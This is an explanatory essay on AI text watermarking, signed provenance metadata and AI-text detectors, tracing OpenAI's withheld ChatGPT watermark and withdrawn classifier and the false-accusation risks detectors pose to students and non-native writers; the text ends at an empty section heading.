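# Why AI companies hesitate to ship safety features that may cost users

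## What these features do and how they can cost a company users

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can build safety features into their AI systems that mark AI output, help other people recognise it, or slow a user down. Some of these features have been released late, and others never. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that it had developed a text watermark and was still considering what to do with it. In 2026 it began to mark ChatGPT's text, but only in the European Union, and it says on its help page that it does so to comply with EU law. The relevant law, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, requires AI output to carry machine-readable marks. A company may delay a feature like this because it fears losing users, but also because it has found that the feature would harm innocent people or fails too often to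 be worth having.

A provenance feature is a mark or record showing that an AI system made or processed a file or text. For example, if someone asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for a chart and saves it as a PNG, the file contains a small signed note recording that Claude was involved.

Detection features, or detectors, let people check whether content they come across was made with AI. A reader who doubts a picture can upload it to a public OpenAI page to learn whether it carries marks from the company's tools. Some detectors look for a watermark, while others, called AI text classifiers, judge writing by its style. OpenAI offered a classifier to teachers in January 2023 (O'Brien and Gecker, 2023, *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat*).

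A friction feature interrupts, slows or restricts use. For example, a chatbot might suggest a break after two hours of conversation or ask for proof of age. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) says that software designers long treated friction as a fault to remove, though some researchers now recommend small interruptions because they give people time to think. A company that earns money from use has a financial reason to avoid friction.

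A safety feature often helps someone other than the person who has to put up with it. A mark on an essay that ChatGPT wrote helps the teacher but not the student. Susser and colleagues find the same split in offices, where an employer may welcome marks that reveal how much staff use an AI service, while the staff may fear surveillance. They also expect providers to have little motivation to supply evidence of AI use when people use AI to write things that others read elsewhere. Friction features are a bit different because they can help the user they interrupt, though that user may still resent the interruption.

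### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather, where choosing "overcast" or "grey" as the next word makes little difference to the reader. A text watermark uses a secret key and the preceding words to steer choices like this one. Over a long passage, the choices form a statistical pattern that readers can't see.

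*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that is easiest to follow. Before each new token, the software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It adds a fixed bonus to the model's raw score for every green token, then draws a token as usual. With lists of equal size and a bonus of 2, a green word and a red word that were equally likely end up with odds of roughly 88 to 12 in favour of green. The lists change with the preceding token, so "grey" may be on the green list in one sentence and the red list in the next. Other designs, including the one Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022 and Google's SynthID-Text, can keep the model's probabilities unchanged and use a secret key to generate the randomness for the draw.

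To test a text, the detector rebuilds the lists from the text's words and counts the green ones. It needs the key but not the model. Someone who writes without knowing the key should choose green words about half the time.

Take a text of 200 words, each with a 50% chance of matching by luck. The expected number of matches is 100, with a standard deviation of √200/2, or about 7.07. Suppose the detector counts 120. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure the surplus with

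z = 2(matches − T/2)/√T

where T is the number of words and z is the distance from the expected count in standard deviations. Here z = 2(120 − 100)/√200 = 2.83. Chance gives a result at least that high about twice in a thousand texts (0.0023 on the normal curve, 0.0028 if one adds up the exact probabilities).

Whether that is strong enough depends on the threshold the detector's operator sets. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set theirs at z = 4, which unmarked text should pass only about three times in 100,000. A 200-word text needs 129 matches to reach it, so the text with 120 is not flagged. The watermark was stronger in their own trial, which used 200-token passages from a small open model. The passages averaged 159.5 matches, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. For a different watermark, *TextSeal* (2026) gives a formula for the threshold at any false-alarm rate the operator will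 accept.

These calculations treat each word as an independent coin toss, but real writing repeats itself. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name forty times gets forty matches from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues favour counting each repeated pair only once.

Short texts give a weak signal because random variation averages out less over a small number of words. Twelve matches in 20 words is the same 60% rate as 120 in 200, but a result at least that high occurs by chance about one time in four. At 600 matches in 1,000 words, the rate is still 60%, but z is 6.3, and a score that high occurs by chance only about once in ten billion times.

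Factual text is also hard to mark because the model has few plausible words to choose from. After "Barack" it may give "Obama" a probability of 99.9%, and even if every alternative were green, a bonus of 2 would raise their combined chance only from 0.1% to about 0.7%. Suppose half the words in the 200-word text are this predictable. About half of those will match whatever the key, so if the other half of the text still matches at 60%, the total drops to 110. Unmarked text would score at least that high by chance about 9% of the time. The same lack of choice makes code very hard to mark. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tried SynthID-Text on two open models in *Watermarks Without Verification*, and detection on code stayed near chance. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting Article 50, allows for these difficulties by not asking for watermarks in code snippets or in outputs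 under 200 tokens, about 150 English words.

Editing replaces the model's choices with someone else's, but light editing damages the watermark less than one might expect. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-token text, fully green at first, in which an attacker who knows the scheme changes 200 tokens. Each change can also spoil the match for the following token, so up to 400 matches are lost. The remaining 600 still give the z of 6.3 just mentioned. A paraphrase, though, replaces far more than a fifth of the words. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, generated five texts with SynthID-Text and had another model paraphrase and summarise each. The detector recognised four of the five originals and none of the ten rewritten versions. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the theory. When a model proofreads a person's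 text, the person has written nearly all the words, so the watermark can only be in the model's few corrections.

### Signed metadata

Content Credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The software that makes or edits a file attaches a cryptographically signed note recording which tool did what and when. Any C2PA reader can check the signature without counting or applying a threshold. OpenAI argued in 2024 that because the metadata is signed, it produces no false positives.

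Susser and colleagues point out that the two methods are almost opposites, since a digital signature should break when someone alters what it covers, while a watermark should survive a fair amount of alteration. The signed note travels alongside the picture or sound, so a screenshot leaves it behind, as do many file conversions. A watermark is part of the content and survives more of these changes, but it carries less information. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) therefore describes putting both on images, with Content Credentials for the detail and SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, in case that detail is lost.

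That pairing is of little use for a chatbot's replies. A reply that someone copies into an email is plain text, with no file to attach a signed note to, as Goedecke (2026) observes in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*. A company that wants a mark to travel with ordinary chat text has to put it in the words themselves, where users are most likely to object.

### Errors and churn

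A false positive is a case that a detector or check wrongly flags, such as a student's own essay reported as AI-made or an adult treated as a minor. The false positive rate is the share of cases that are flagged among those that should not be. A false negative is a case that the detector or check should flag but misses, such as AI text that passes as human or a minor who passes as an adult.

A stricter detection threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. OpenAI's help page reports tests of its text watermark in the EU's 24 official languages, with the false positive rate held at 1%. Before OpenAI strengthened the watermark, the detector caught 69.0% of the Spanish texts and 42.2% of the Romanian ones. OpenAI can strengthen the watermark for languages where detection is weaker, which improved detection somewhat in the tests.

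Correct results can also mislead. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text which a person wrote and Claude translated can carry Claude's mark. The detector is right, since Claude chose the words, but a teacher who takes the result as proof of cheating may accuse someone who worked out every argument in the essay. A missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the text either, because the text may be too short or too heavily edited for the mark to be detected, or may come from a model without a watermark.

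Churn is the share of users or subscribers who leave in a given period. If 30 of 1,000 subscribers cancel in a month, monthly churn is 3%. Churn does not include subscribers who stay but ask half as many questions, although the company may care about that lost use nearly as much.

### Why a company might hold a feature back

The user-loss explanation is that companies expect a safety feature to drive people away or make them use the product less. People may believe that a watermark spoils the writing, or may not want others to know they had help. OpenAI had some evidence for this worry. Willison (2024) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report on a survey the company ran in April 2023, in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI deployed watermarks and a rival did not. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people will do, and using a product less is not the same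 as leaving it. If user loss is the main reason for delay, companies should ship marks that nobody notices sooner than features that users do notice.

The false-positive explanation is that a company holds back because wrong flags hurt people and it may be held responsible for them. Srinivasan (2024) writes in *Detecting AI fingerprints* that even a 1% false positive rate is probably too high for use in education. A low rate still produces many wrong accusations when a detector checks millions of texts. OpenAI raised a related worry in 2024, that a text watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid. This harm can occur even when detection is perfectly accurate. A company with these concerns should be more willing to release signed metadata than an essay detector, and should keep a detector of doubtful accuracy away from people who would punish others based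 on its results.

The first-mover problem is that a company might accept a safety feature's drawbacks if its rivals accepted them too, but refuse to accept them alone. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday argue that early adopters of watermarks risk losing users to competitors who offer unmarked output. Going first may also achieve little, because a student set on cheating can switch to an unmarked model. Willison concludes that a watermark is then both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a provider in this position pays for the watermark without getting the full social benefit. These arguments are about incentives and aren't backed by data on users leaving. If they are right, a law that binds every competitor should remove most of the reluctance. The user-loss explanation alone doesn't predict this, because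 users who dislike age checks might leave even if every chatbot had them.

A competing explanation is that the feature does not work well enough. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) introduced Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, and attributed the earlier absence of text watermarks from commercial products to demanding requirements for quality, detectability and computing efficiency. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, an expert study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) found that existing methods come close to meeting each of the AI Act's requirements separately, but that no single method meets them all. If a mark survives editing, a forger can change the text's meaning and leave the provider's mark in place, but marks that resist forgery are easy to remove. Combining a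 watermark with signed metadata does not fully solve this problem, because the forger can remove the metadata and then edit the text.

How well a detector needs to work depends on its use, however. A detector that misses half of all AI text is unreliable for judging one student's essay, but it could still help a university estimate how much of its students' work comes from AI. Susser and colleagues recommend this use and compare it to testing wastewater for disease. A company that cites technical weakness therefore has a good case against using detectors on individual essays, but a much weaker case against using them for such estimates.

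## OpenAI's unreleased watermark for ChatGPT text, 2022 to 2024

In the spring of 2022 OpenAI asked Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, to spend a year working on AI safety. Aaronson specialized in the theory of quantum computing and doubted at first that he was the right person. He later told Filan (2023), in an interview for the podcast AXRP, that he spent that summer looking for something useful a theorist could do. Part of the idea came from trolls on his blog who were convincingly impersonating other people. He saw that language models would make this much easier. Spam, propaganda and cheating on term papers also tend to work only if nobody notices that a machine wrote the text.

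Aaronson considered other ways to detect AI-written text. OpenAI could log everything its models write and check suspicious texts against the log, but the answers might reveal what other customers had been writing. It could also train a classifier to tell human text from machine text. Aaronson expected that the classifier would need constant improvement, because language models are designed to predict what a person would write and keep getting better at it. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in July 2023. A watermark avoids both problems. OpenAI's servers pick each word from the model's list of candidates, so the company can add one by changing how they pick.

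Aaronson described the plan publicly in November 2022, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk to a student club. Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, had built a working prototype, and Aaronson hoped that OpenAI would include the watermark in future GPT releases. A student asked whether he could delay it until May 2026, after graduation. OpenAI did not extend its provenance features to text until October 2026, and then only in the EU.

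### Aaronson's sampling rule

Aaronson's rule replaces the usual random draw of the next token with a calculation, in which p is the probability that the model gives a candidate:

1. For each candidate, the software takes the candidate and the four tokens before it, and feeds all five into a pseudorandom function together with a secret key. The result is a number r between 0 and 1. It looks random to anyone without the key, but anyone with the key can compute it again.
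2. The software raises r to the power 1/p.
3. It writes the candidate with the highest result.

In *Watermarking of AI-Generated Text* (2023), the law firm Cravath gives an example in which the text so far is "I went to the library before it" and the two most probable next words are "closed" (p = 0.40) and "rained" (p = 0.30). The key happens to assign r = 0.3 to "closed" and r = 0.9 to "rained". Each word's score is r^(1/p), so "closed" scores 0.3^(1/0.40), or about 0.05, and "rained" scores 0.9^(1/0.30), or about 0.70. The three other candidates all score below 0.25, so the software writes "rained", although "closed" was more probable.

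Over many spots, the rule chooses words with exactly the model's probabilities, even though it overrides the model in this one. An example with two words shows why.

Suppose the only candidates are "grey", with p = 0.75, and "overcast", with p = 0.25. The exponents 1/p are 4/3 and 4, so "grey" wins when

r(grey)^(4/3) > r(overcast)^4, which is the same as r(grey) > r(overcast)³.

If r is 0.9 for "overcast", its cube is 0.729, and "grey" wins only if its own r is above 0.729, which happens 27.1% of the time. If r is 0.5 for "overcast", its cube is 0.125, and "grey" wins 87.5% of the time. Since r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the cube averages ∫x³dx = 1/4. "Grey" therefore wins 1 − 1/4 = 75% of the time, which is the probability the model assigned it. The same reasoning works for any pair of probabilities, and Aaronson told Filan that one can prove the result for any number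 of candidates.

With a fixed key, the scheme always chooses the same word after the same context, so a repeated prompt would bring back the same reply. To avoid this, Aaronson suggested mixing in some truly random draws, which weakens the watermark a little.

The detector doesn't know the prompt, so it can't recover the values of p. It doesn't need them. It recomputes r for every run of five tokens in the text and adds up

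ln(1/(1 − r)).

An r of 0.3 adds 0.36 to the score, and an r of 0.9 adds 2.30. In text written without the key, the values of r are spread evenly, and each token adds 1 on average. Marked text scores higher because candidates with a high r were more likely to be chosen. Where the model was evenly split between two words, the chosen word adds 1.5 on average. Two hundred such choices would score about 300, while 200 tokens of unmarked text would score about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. Where the model was certain of the next word, that word adds 1 on average, as in unmarked text.

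Aaronson also proved how much text the detector needs. The number of tokens grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) · log(1/α)

where δ is the average entropy per token (roughly, how undecided the model is) and α is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer. If the model is half as undecided, the detector needs four times as much text. Greater certainty costs much less. Going from one error in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the length.

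In tests of the prototype, a few hundred tokens gave what Aaronson called "a reasonable signal". The watermark could survive a few inserted or deleted words, or reordered sentences, because most runs of five tokens stayed intact, but not paraphrasing by a second AI model. Aaronson also did not know how to stop a student who asked for an essay in French and put it through Google Translate. He acknowledged these limits from the start, well before OpenAI cited them as reasons for withholding the watermark.

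### What people told OpenAI in April 2023

In April 2023 Aaronson said that OpenAI was still weighing the pros and cons of using the watermark. That month the company ran two surveys, which became public only when the *Wall Street Journal* obtained internal documents in 2024. Willison quotes the results. In the first survey, of people worldwide, supporters of an AI detection tool outnumbered opponents by four to one. In the second, of ChatGPT users, 69% expected cheating detection technology to produce false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if its text carried watermarks and a competitor's did not.

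Several outlets misreported the last result. BGR reported that about a third of users would stop using the chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content* reported that 30% said they would probably switch to a rival. TechSpot kept the phrase "less often" but omitted the condition about a rival, and called the result the likely main reason for the delay.

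The reported answers don't show how much less people would use ChatGPT. If 30% of users, with average habits, cut back by a tenth, such as from ten questions a week to nine, total use would fall by 3%. It would fall by 15% if they halved their use, and by 30% if they all left.

OpenAI asked these users how they would react if ChatGPT's text were watermarked and a rival's were not, and the condition about the rival matters just as much. The reported results don't show what users would do if every chatbot watermarked its text. If the 30% had shrunk to 5% in that case, OpenAI's main problem would have been moving first. If it had stayed at 30%, users would have been objecting to watermarks themselves, and a common rule for all companies would not have helped much.

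It is also unclear how well such answers predict behaviour. The question told people about the watermark and pointed them to a way around it. In daily use nobody would see the mark, and changing to another chatbot takes some effort, so the survey may well overstate the loss of users. It could also understate the loss, because few students will tell the company that they plan to cheat, and some users who didn't care in April might have cared a great deal once a university began punishing people based on the mark. The alternatives also improved, and Willison notes that by August 2024 several companies offered highly capable models.

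Google later compared watermarked and unmarked Gemini replies in a live test covering nearly 20 million replies. Users were equally satisfied with both, according to CJR, a magazine about journalism. This is good evidence that a watermark doesn't spoil the writing. But a thumbs-up on a reply doesn't show whether the user would stay once a teacher or an employer could test for the mark, which was OpenAI's more serious worry.

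The fear of false accusations, which 69% of these users shared, is a more sympathetic reason for caution than lost revenue. However, the question was about cheating detection technology in general, and the detectors that people knew in April 2023 were classifiers. Aaronson told Filan that people were amusing themselves by getting these classifiers to flag Shakespeare and parts of the Bible as AI-written. Some of the 69% may have been judging those tools, which work differently from a watermark.

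### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023 OpenAI, Google and several other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. The description quoted in CJR sounds very broad. It mentions "robust technical mechanisms" to tell users when content is AI-generated, "such as a watermarking system". If the commitments covered text, OpenAI had promised a feature that it then withheld.

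The commitment itself was narrower. In OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, which sets out its wording, the companies agree to develop ways for users to tell whether "audio or visual content" is AI-generated, through provenance, watermarking or both. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) uses almost the same words. One news story, DW's *AI*, listed text among the things the companies would mark, then quoted a White House official who said that the plan "applies to audio and visual content".

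So OpenAI did not break its word by leaving ChatGPT's text unmarked. It did act on images and audio. Anna Makanju, then its vice president of global affairs, listed three measures in a letter answering Senator Mark Warner's questions about an industry accord on election deepfakes (Makanju 2024): signed metadata on images from DALL·E 3, a detector for those images, and an audio watermark in an experimental voice model. She did not mention the text watermark, but one shouldn't read much into that, because Warner had asked about elections and she was writing about audiovisual media.

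### The internal debate and the report of August 2024

OpenAI began discussing the watermarking tool internally before it released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Develops Technology Detecting 99% of Plagiarism in ChatGPT Writings*. On 4 August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the tool had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person told the newspaper, as quoted in Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024). The *Journal* attributed the delay to employees who "wavered" between OpenAI's stated commitment to transparency and the wish to attract and keep users.

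Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Hesitant to Release ChatGPT Detection Tool* recounts that staff who wanted to release the watermark argued it would do a lot to help teachers recognise homework written by AI. Opponents had worried, among other things, that it would make ChatGPT write worse. But the watermark didn't appear to affect quality, as one would expect from Aaronson's mathematics. That objection lost its force, yet OpenAI still didn't release the watermark.

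Another worry was who should have the detector. If everyone had it, somebody might work out the watermark's pattern. Aaronson had made a similar point to Filan about publishing the secret key. Anyone could then check a text, but a cheat could keep editing until the mark disappeared, and a prankster could produce something vile and mark it as OpenAI's. The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024) reports that employees discussed giving the detector only to educators, or to outside companies that help schools find plagiarism. It also reports that at a meeting in early June 2024, staff decided to look at less controversial alternatives. They wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation, and believed that without one OpenAI would risk its "credibility as responsible actors".

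OpenAI's interest in legislation would be expected of a company that could lose users by acting before its competitors. It also backed AB 3211, a California watermarking bill that would have applied to those competitors too. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules*, it did so even though a trade association it belongs to had called the bill "unworkable". But in the letter of support, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote about photorealistic content, so the letter is weak evidence that OpenAI would have welcomed a rule on text.

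### What "99.9% effective" meant

OpenAI's internal documents described the watermarks as "99.9% effective when enough new text is created by ChatGPT". The figure was the most repeated in the coverage, but many retellings left out the condition about enough new text. Asia Business Daily, for instance, wrote that the tool could identify assignments written by ChatGPT with 99.9% accuracy.

"Effective" is vague. It could mean that the detector catches 999 of every 1,000 marked texts, which doesn't measure how often it flags human writing. It could also mean a level of confidence, which is how Aaronson used 99.9% when he spoke to Filan. Even if it meant a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag about 900 of every 900,000 essays that students wrote unaided.

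Justin Fisher raised two objections in a comment at Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers. The better one is that "99.9% effective" applies to text fresh from ChatGPT, while teachers receive essays that students have cut, rearranged and partly rewritten. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell from that figure how the detector would do on those essays. Fisher also objected that "enough new text" might mean many books' worth, which is probably too pessimistic, since Aaronson's prototype picked up a signal in a few hundred tokens.

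### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI responded on the day of the report by updating a blog post from May. The company confirmed that the watermark existed, called it "highly accurate" even after small edits to the text, and gave its reasons for not releasing it.

The watermark was easy to evade. OpenAI wrote that translating the text or having another AI model reword it would defeat the watermark. A user could also evade it without other software by asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting those characters. This works because each number r depends on five neighbouring tokens, which included the special characters when ChatGPT chose its words. After the user deletes them, the detector computes its numbers from different runs of tokens and finds nothing unusual.

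All of this is true, but it justifies withholding the watermark only if a mark that can be evaded is useless. Nate Sharadin, another commenter at Daily Nous, thought it was, because any capable model can paraphrase the text. A commenter named Ian, who had taught for 15 years, compared a watermark to a speed limit, which slows most drivers even though a determined one can break it. In his experience, students who cheat rarely bother to cover their tracks. Neither had data, but OpenAI's decisions are closer to Ian's view. It had been adding signed metadata to every DALL·E 3 image in ChatGPT since early 2024, even though it acknowledged in the same blog post that people can remove it.

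OpenAI said it treated images differently because audiovisual content is widely considered riskier. That is a fair reason to work on images first, but a less convincing one for leaving a text tool unused for a year after it was ready.

The ease of evasion also makes the fear of losing users less convincing, because a student who can remove the watermark in a minute has little reason to leave ChatGPT. The watermark would mostly remain in text from people who don't know about it, don't care, or see no reason to hide their use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's remaining argument was about some of these people.

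OpenAI argued that a watermark could stigmatize non-native English speakers, and said its own research supported this. Its concern was that readers would think less of people who had used ChatGPT legitimately if they found out. Gizmodo and Tom's Hardware instead took the argument to mean that the detector might be biased against these writers, as some classifiers are. A classifier may mislabel a non-native speaker's own plain prose as machine-written, but a watermark detector doesn't rely on style, so it should be no more likely to flag their prose than anyone else's.

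This is a serious ethical reason and also a commercial one, because the people it would protect are customers. Simon, a commenter at Daily Nous, made a similar case for business users. He imagined a government report at least as good as any other that people would reject if they knew AI had helped write it. Another commenter, DoubleA, replied that if readers would reject a text on learning how it was made, they have all the more reason to want to know. They disagree about whether readers are entitled to that information even when they will use it unfairly. OpenAI could have reduced the harm without settling this, for example by giving the detector only to schools that allow AI as a language aid. The blog post gives no figures from the research it mentions, so outsiders can't judge how large the harm would have been.

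OpenAI also cited the total number of false positives across large volumes of text. This objection is strong for short texts such as emails and online comments, but weaker for long essays, where an operator can use a far stricter threshold. Aaronson's formula implies that doubling the minimum length needed for an error rate of one in a thousand would allow a rate of one in a million. OpenAI was looking into signed metadata for text as an alternative, but said this research was at an early stage.

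An OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement printed by Gizmodo that the company was being deliberate because of the watermark's "likely impact on the broader ecosystem beyond OpenAI". The Decoder wrote that if OpenAI adopted a watermark before the industry had a standard, it might lose users and solve little.

The strongest evidence against OpenAI is its treatment of its image detector. In May 2024, on the same page, it invited research labs and journalism nonprofits to apply to test the detector, saying it wanted outsiders to find the weaknesses. It also published the error rates. The detector caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images that no AI had made, but it attributed 5 to 10% of other companies' AI images to DALL·E 3. OpenAI could have run a similar trial for text by giving testers a batch of watermarked samples, without marking customers' replies.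 The trial would have shown how well the watermark survives a student's editing and how often it flags people who wrote every word themselves, and OpenAI would have lost hardly any users.

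## OpenAI's withdrawn text classifier and the cost of false accusations

On 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI released a free AI text classifier. The company was still debating the watermark, but the classifier didn't need one. OpenAI trained a language model to distinguish between human and AI writing, using pairs of texts on the same topic, one by a person and one by a language model. The AI texts came from OpenAI's own models and those of other organisations, so the classifier was meant to recognise more than ChatGPT's writing.

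OpenAI's classifier was bad at detecting AI-written text. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a "challenge set" of English texts, it labelled 26% of the AI texts "likely AI-written" and wrongly gave 9% of the human texts the same label. Researchers usually fill such a set with difficult examples, so the classifier may have done better on ordinary essays. OpenAI also warned that it was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, worked much worse outside English, and could be extremely confident in a wrong answer when a text was unlike its training data. The company told people not to use the result as their main reason for a decision. At the launch, Fortune (2023) quoted Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, as saying that the classifier "will be wrong sometimes".

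OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy", and those error rates are enough to explain the decision. The launch is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's later caution, because the company released a detector that wrongly flagged 9% of human texts and then withheld a watermark described in its own documents as 99.9% effective. The classifier was meant to detect AI text from any company, so a student gained little by leaving ChatGPT for a rival, whereas the watermark would have exposed only ChatGPT's users. The first-mover problem therefore fits OpenAI's choices better than a fear of false positives does. But the classifier came first, and OpenAI may have become more careful after six months of offering a detector that was so often wrong.

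### Why most of the flags would be wrong

Suppose a teacher receives 1,000 essays, and AI wrote 100 of them. The classifier flags 26 of those 100. It also flags 9% of the 900 human essays, which is 81. About three in four of the 107 flags are therefore wrong.

A better detector might catch 80% of AI essays and have a false positive rate of 1%. It would flag 80 AI essays and 9 human ones, and about one flag in ten would be wrong. In general, the share of wrong flags is

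(1 − p)f / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of essays that AI wrote, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false positive rate.

The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how many essays AI wrote, which the teacher doesn't know. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the better detector flags 16 of them and about 10 human ones, so nearly four in ten flags are wrong. A flag is therefore least reliable in a class where few students cheat. The same arithmetic applies to age checks that mistake adults for minors.

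Students also hand in more than one essay. If each of ten essays has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, an honest student has a 9.6% chance of at least one. The errors are probably not independent, because a detector that misclassifies a student's style as AI writing once may do it again. Fewer students would then face a false flag, but some would face several, and a teacher could easily take the second as confirmation of the first.

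### How accurate commercial detectors are now

Companies such as Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai sell AI text classifiers that make far fewer false accusations than OpenAI's did. Researchers usually measure the false accusation rate on writing from before ChatGPT, which they can safely assume is human. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used news, blogs, reviews, résumés and novels. The research group Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on passages by established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes a larger test on abstracts.

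| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* | 5,000 | 0.02% | not tested | not tested |

A detector with a false positive rate of 0% in a small sample may still wrongly flag other texts. One that wrongly flags 0.6% of human-written texts overall would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none in a sample of 495. Genre matters too, since 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false positives in Epoch AI's test were on fiction.

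None of these samples consists of student essays. The closest evidence comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), which examines applications to a US master's programme in public policy that required five essays from each applicant. Among those who applied before ChatGPT could have helped them, GPTZero flagged at least one essay for 0.8% of applicants and Pangram for 0.3%.

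At Pangram's rate of one error in 5,000 abstracts, there would be about one false accusation for every 5,000 essays, even if students wrote nine-tenths of them unaided. So the base-rate argument, which was decisive against OpenAI's classifier, is weak against the best current detectors when the text is entirely human.

These detectors miss a lot of AI text in return. Pangram labelled 26.5% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the social sciences as fully human, and 45.2% of those in the health sciences. Epoch AI found that all three detectors caught nearly everything AI wrote from a simple prompt. But when the AI imitated a particular author's style after seeing five passages of their writing, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%.

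Detectors also flag text that a person wrote and AI then polished. Karr and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of existing abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The instructions allowed more than grammar correction, so a teacher who bans AI rewriting would call these flags correct, while one who allows help with language would call them false accusations. Neither could tell from the score which kind of help a student had.

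Karr and colleagues then ran the texts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to get past detectors. Fewer than 4% of the AI rewrites were still flagged. Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram withstood another humanizer, StealthGPT, so the result depends on which detector and humanizer are used, and when. But a student who openly uses AI to tidy a paragraph may be more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write the essay and then disguises it.

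### Non-native writers of English

The best-known evidence that classifiers treat some people unfairly comes from a 2023 study led by Weixin Liang, who describes it again in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The study tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) gives the average for the American essays as 5.1%.

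The proposed cause of the false accusations was perplexity, a measure of how improbable each word is, according to a language model, given the words before it. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models favour probable words. People with a small vocabulary in their second language also tend to choose common words, so a detector that relies on perplexity can mistake their writing for AI text.

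Al Ali and colleagues measured the same English essays with a newer model and again found the TOEFL essays more predictable. In Czech, they found non-native writing less predictable, because the effect of more grammatical errors outweighed that of a smaller vocabulary. The three types of detector they tried, one of them commercial, showed no systematic bias against non-native writers of Czech. This result can't settle whether detectors are biased in English, where the original problem arose.

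For texts in English, Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero or Pangram wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken an English test, more often than others. These applicants wrote well enough to apply to a competitive graduate programme, so weaker writers might fare differently. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts that Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, also said it found a significant gap only in texts under 300 words, though the company was describing its own product.

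False positive rates still vary enormously among free detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT, and the rates ranged from 0% to 100%. When they tested versions of the same manuscripts corrected by a human editor, one detector's false positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6% and another's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. One of the researchers works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the manuscripts, and the sample has no native writers for comparison. The results do show, however, that a writer can't reliably avoid a false flag by having someone improve the English.

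So the 61% figure is a poor guide to the leading commercial detectors of 2026, although it may still describe some free ones. Non-native writers face another risk even when detection is accurate, because they use AI more. In the latest admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay for 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. The programme banned AI, but where a school allows it for language help, the detector would flag many people who had followed the rules. OpenAI cited a similar harm when it withheld its watermark.

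### What accusations have done to students

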